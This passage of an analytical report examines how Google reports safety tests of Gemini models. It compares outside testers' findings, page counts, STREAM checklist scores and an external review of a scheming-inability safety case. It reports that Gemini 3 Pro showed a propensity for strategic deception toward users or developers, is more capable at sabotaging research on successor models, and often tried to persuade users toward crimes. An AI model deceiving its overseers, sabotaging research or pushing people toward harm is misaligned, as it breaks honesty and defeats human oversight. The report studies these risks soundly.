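| AI research | Sabotage of research on successor models | Better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models, but unreliable at complex sabotage |
| Misalignment | Chances to gain an advantage by deception, scheming or sabotage | Inclined to deceive in some circumstances |

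Google describes the outside testers' results on weapons, hacking and research sabotage as consistent with its own. This is somewhat reassuring because the testers chose their methods independently. The outside tests add most where they covered something Google's did not. For example, Google's conclusion on weapons groups all "low to medium resourced" attackers together, but the outside testers found that how much the model helped depended on the user's training.

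The finding on deception is the most important of the six. The testers put the model in situations where it could benefit from misleading a user or developer about what it had done. Google reports that the model showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts thought such behaviour might occasionally affect people who use the model as an agent. They judged severe harm very unlikely, because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness.

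That reply fits Google's test scores, but it means the model is safe partly because it is bad at deception. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed stronger situational awareness, which made it more important to know whether the model was still inclined to deceive, but Google reported no test of this in the model's card.

The finding is also easy to miss because it appears on page 17 of the framework report, and the summary table near the front gives only the scores for stealth and situational awareness.

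Google describes the rate of harmful answers in the manipulation test as "low" but gives no figure. Among 75,000 answers, a rate of 1% would mean 750 overtly harmful ones, and 0.1% would mean 75.

The Argon report has about a page on outside tests in each of the three misuse areas, where the Gemini 3 Pro report has a paragraph or two. It also has a general section on outside testing and another on work with other third parties. The chapter on loss of control has no heading for outside tests in its first 30 pages, although deception was the most troubling outside finding about Gemini 3 Pro. Google may cover these tests under another heading.

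### Results that outsiders published themselves

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists the assessments it has contributed to companies' system cards, which are safety documents similar to Google's model cards. In August 2026 the list had 16 entries, some covering two models. Twelve were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. None was for Google, although Google names Apollo as a tester of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.

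Each entry states what Apollo Research assessed and found. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Apollo says it declined to give a formal assessment. Readers know this because Apollo's involvement was public. If an unnamed tester of Gemini had declined, readers would probably never have known.

Other researchers test the public versions of Gemini without an invitation. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models will try to talk people into harmful acts. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI and elsewhere, instructed each model to persuade a user of a statement, then supplied a reply in which the user objected. They recorded whether the model tried to persuade the user.

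The statements range from the claim that cake is better than pie to incitement to murder, human trafficking and child abuse. On the clearly harmful ones, Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade the user about 90% of the time at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at the high setting. The rate was 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and near zero for the rival models GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 at either setting. The wording of the instruction made some difference, but Gemini 3 Pro still tried 75% of the time after the team removed two sentences, one of which presented the task as a research study.

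These figures and the "low" rate that Google reported from the 75,000 prompts can both be right, because an average over many kinds of prompt can be low even when the model rarely refuses one kind. According to Kowal and colleagues, leading models refuse virtually every direct request for help with a crime, yet many will agree to persuade someone else to commit it. If 2% of the 75,000 prompts had asked for this kind of persuasion and the model had complied with 90% of them, those answers would have added only 1.8 percentage points to the overall rate.

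The test measures attempts at this kind of persuasion, and the team notes that nobody can ethically test on people whether it succeeds. Results varied greatly from one Gemini Pro release to the next, and Gemini 3 Flash made far fewer attempts than 3 Pro. This is a reason for caution when applying outside tests of an earlier version to a later one, since two versions with similar abilities may differ in what they will do.

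Kowal and colleagues also question Google's interpretation of its 610-person study, which found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 Pro. On one measure of changed opinions, the odds for Gemini 3 Pro were more than double those for 2.5 Pro, but the error bars covered nearly the whole chart. Kowal and colleagues conclude that Gemini 3 Pro is most likely more persuasive and that Google had too little data to show it. The estimate supports that conclusion, but with error bars this wide, the results are also consistent with no improvement. Google's summary is accurate, but only the chart shows that the estimate was higher for Gemini 3 Pro.

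### Page counts

In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared how seven developers reported on dangerous capabilities. It listed the tests in each risk area, labelled the level of detail and counted pages. The table shows the four longest accounts of safety tests.

| Document | All pages | General safety tests | Dangerous capabilities | Outside tests |
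|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 122 | 10.5 | 36 | 2 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 31.5 | 7 | 16 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Google) | 17 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 14.5 | 2 | 1 | — |

Google ranks a distant third by length, but the institute rated the detail in its card as high for cyberattacks, AI research and scheming, and as moderate for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's document has twice as many pages on dangerous capabilities, yet the institute rated its detail the same or lower in all four areas.

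The raw page totals are also hard to compare because Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents each cover two models. Google gave 47% of its card to dangerous capabilities, close to OpenAI's 51% and well above Anthropic's 30%, though Anthropic had another 29 pages on alignment. The page counts are most informative when they are very low. Google's half page is too short to explain the methods and results of several outside groups, however well it is written.

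In a later comparison, which includes models from as late as September 2025, the Future of Life Institute replaced the page counts and labels with more useful descriptions of the tests' scope and methods. It notes that the final safety tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI used the same version of the model that the company released, but it has no such note for Google.

The later comparison also wrongly lists the key skills benchmark for hacking as having 8 challenges. It has 48, of which 8 are easy. Reviewers who summarise hundreds of pages will make some errors like this, so a rating is a poor substitute for reading the document.

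### Checklists

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared documents on three models from the spring of 2025 with STREAM, a 28-criterion standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The criteria include whether a company states the number of questions, how it scored the answers and how well human experts did. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, and all three authors then settled the disagreements. Before finalising the scores, they invited the companies' safety teams to object.

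The 27 June version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro document met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test, even with partial credit. The best score for Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23. OpenAI's o3 document met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. None of the three companies printed an example question or said what result would prove its conclusion wrong.

The review's most useful contribution is a comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts, which Google had left out. Google's chart showed the model beside earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the scores had risen but not whether they were high. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other published work. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The comparison is unfair to the experts on the virology test, because they had to pick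 every correct answer while the model had to pick only one.

This doesn't overturn Google's conclusion that the model was below the critical capability level (CCL) for weapons of mass destruction, since an attack takes more than knowledge. But when a model scores as well as experts, its scores can't help show that it is safe.

The checklist and the Future of Life Institute's labels don't agree well. The institute labelled both Google's and OpenAI's reporting on biology and chemistry as moderate, but OpenAI's best checklist score, as a share of the applicable criteria, was about twice Google's. In both of its comparisons, the institute also credited Google with human baselines in this area, but Reed and colleagues found none. The two groups may have read different versions of the card or counted different things as a baseline.

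The STREAM checklist excludes red teaming and studies with people, and the scores for Gemini concern only multiple-choice tests. Google's verdict depended at least as much on specialists who read the model's written answers. Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI found that automatically graded benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's evaluations of biological risk, compared with about 50% for OpenAI and 40% for Anthropic. The checklist therefore covers most of Google's evaluations by number, but that count gives an automated test the same weight as weeks of work by experts.

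Most of the criteria can be met by stating or describing something, so a company could score well by clearly describing a bad test. This flaw is partly offset because readers could then see that the test was bad. The equal weighting of the criteria is a larger problem. For example, only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test, which is helpful, but the missing expert scores matter more for judging the danger.

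Under STREAM, a company can also get credit for details it says it is withholding because they are sensitive, if a third party vouches for them. Google could ask its outside testers to do this for the threat models it keeps private.

### A review of the argument itself

A long document that satisfies every item on a checklist can still omit a way a model could cause harm, and finding that gap requires someone to examine the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. It starts from the principle that a safety case should convince readers, with evidence, that the risk is within an acceptable bound.

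The reviewers worked out other routes to harm, weighed the evidence from the stealth and situational-awareness tests, and searched for claims that contradicted the theory behind them. They also developed the most promising objections into full counter-arguments. This suits a safety case because the people who write it naturally look for supporting evidence, and a separate team has more reason to look for what would defeat it.

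Such a review depends on what the company has published. Google DeepMind had described its reasoning and its tests for scheming in a research paper. Outsiders could not review the conclusion about weapons for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in the same way, because Google kept that safety case private.

A careful review also takes time. Barrett and colleagues published theirs on 23 April 2026, 13 months after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and two months after it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The review's general lessons can still improve the next safety case, but it came too late to inform anyone's decision about using Gemini 2.5 Pro when it was new.

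Quicker reviews go out of date as well. In *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, Mowshowitz found no important surprises in Google's technical report and put more weight on Google improving its models "incrementally and silently". Mowshowitz warned that people who hadn't used Gemini for months might underestimate it. The Future of Life Institute's later comparison correctly places Gemini 2.5 Pro below the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction, but Deep Think, a newer version of the same model, had crossed that threshold in August 2025.
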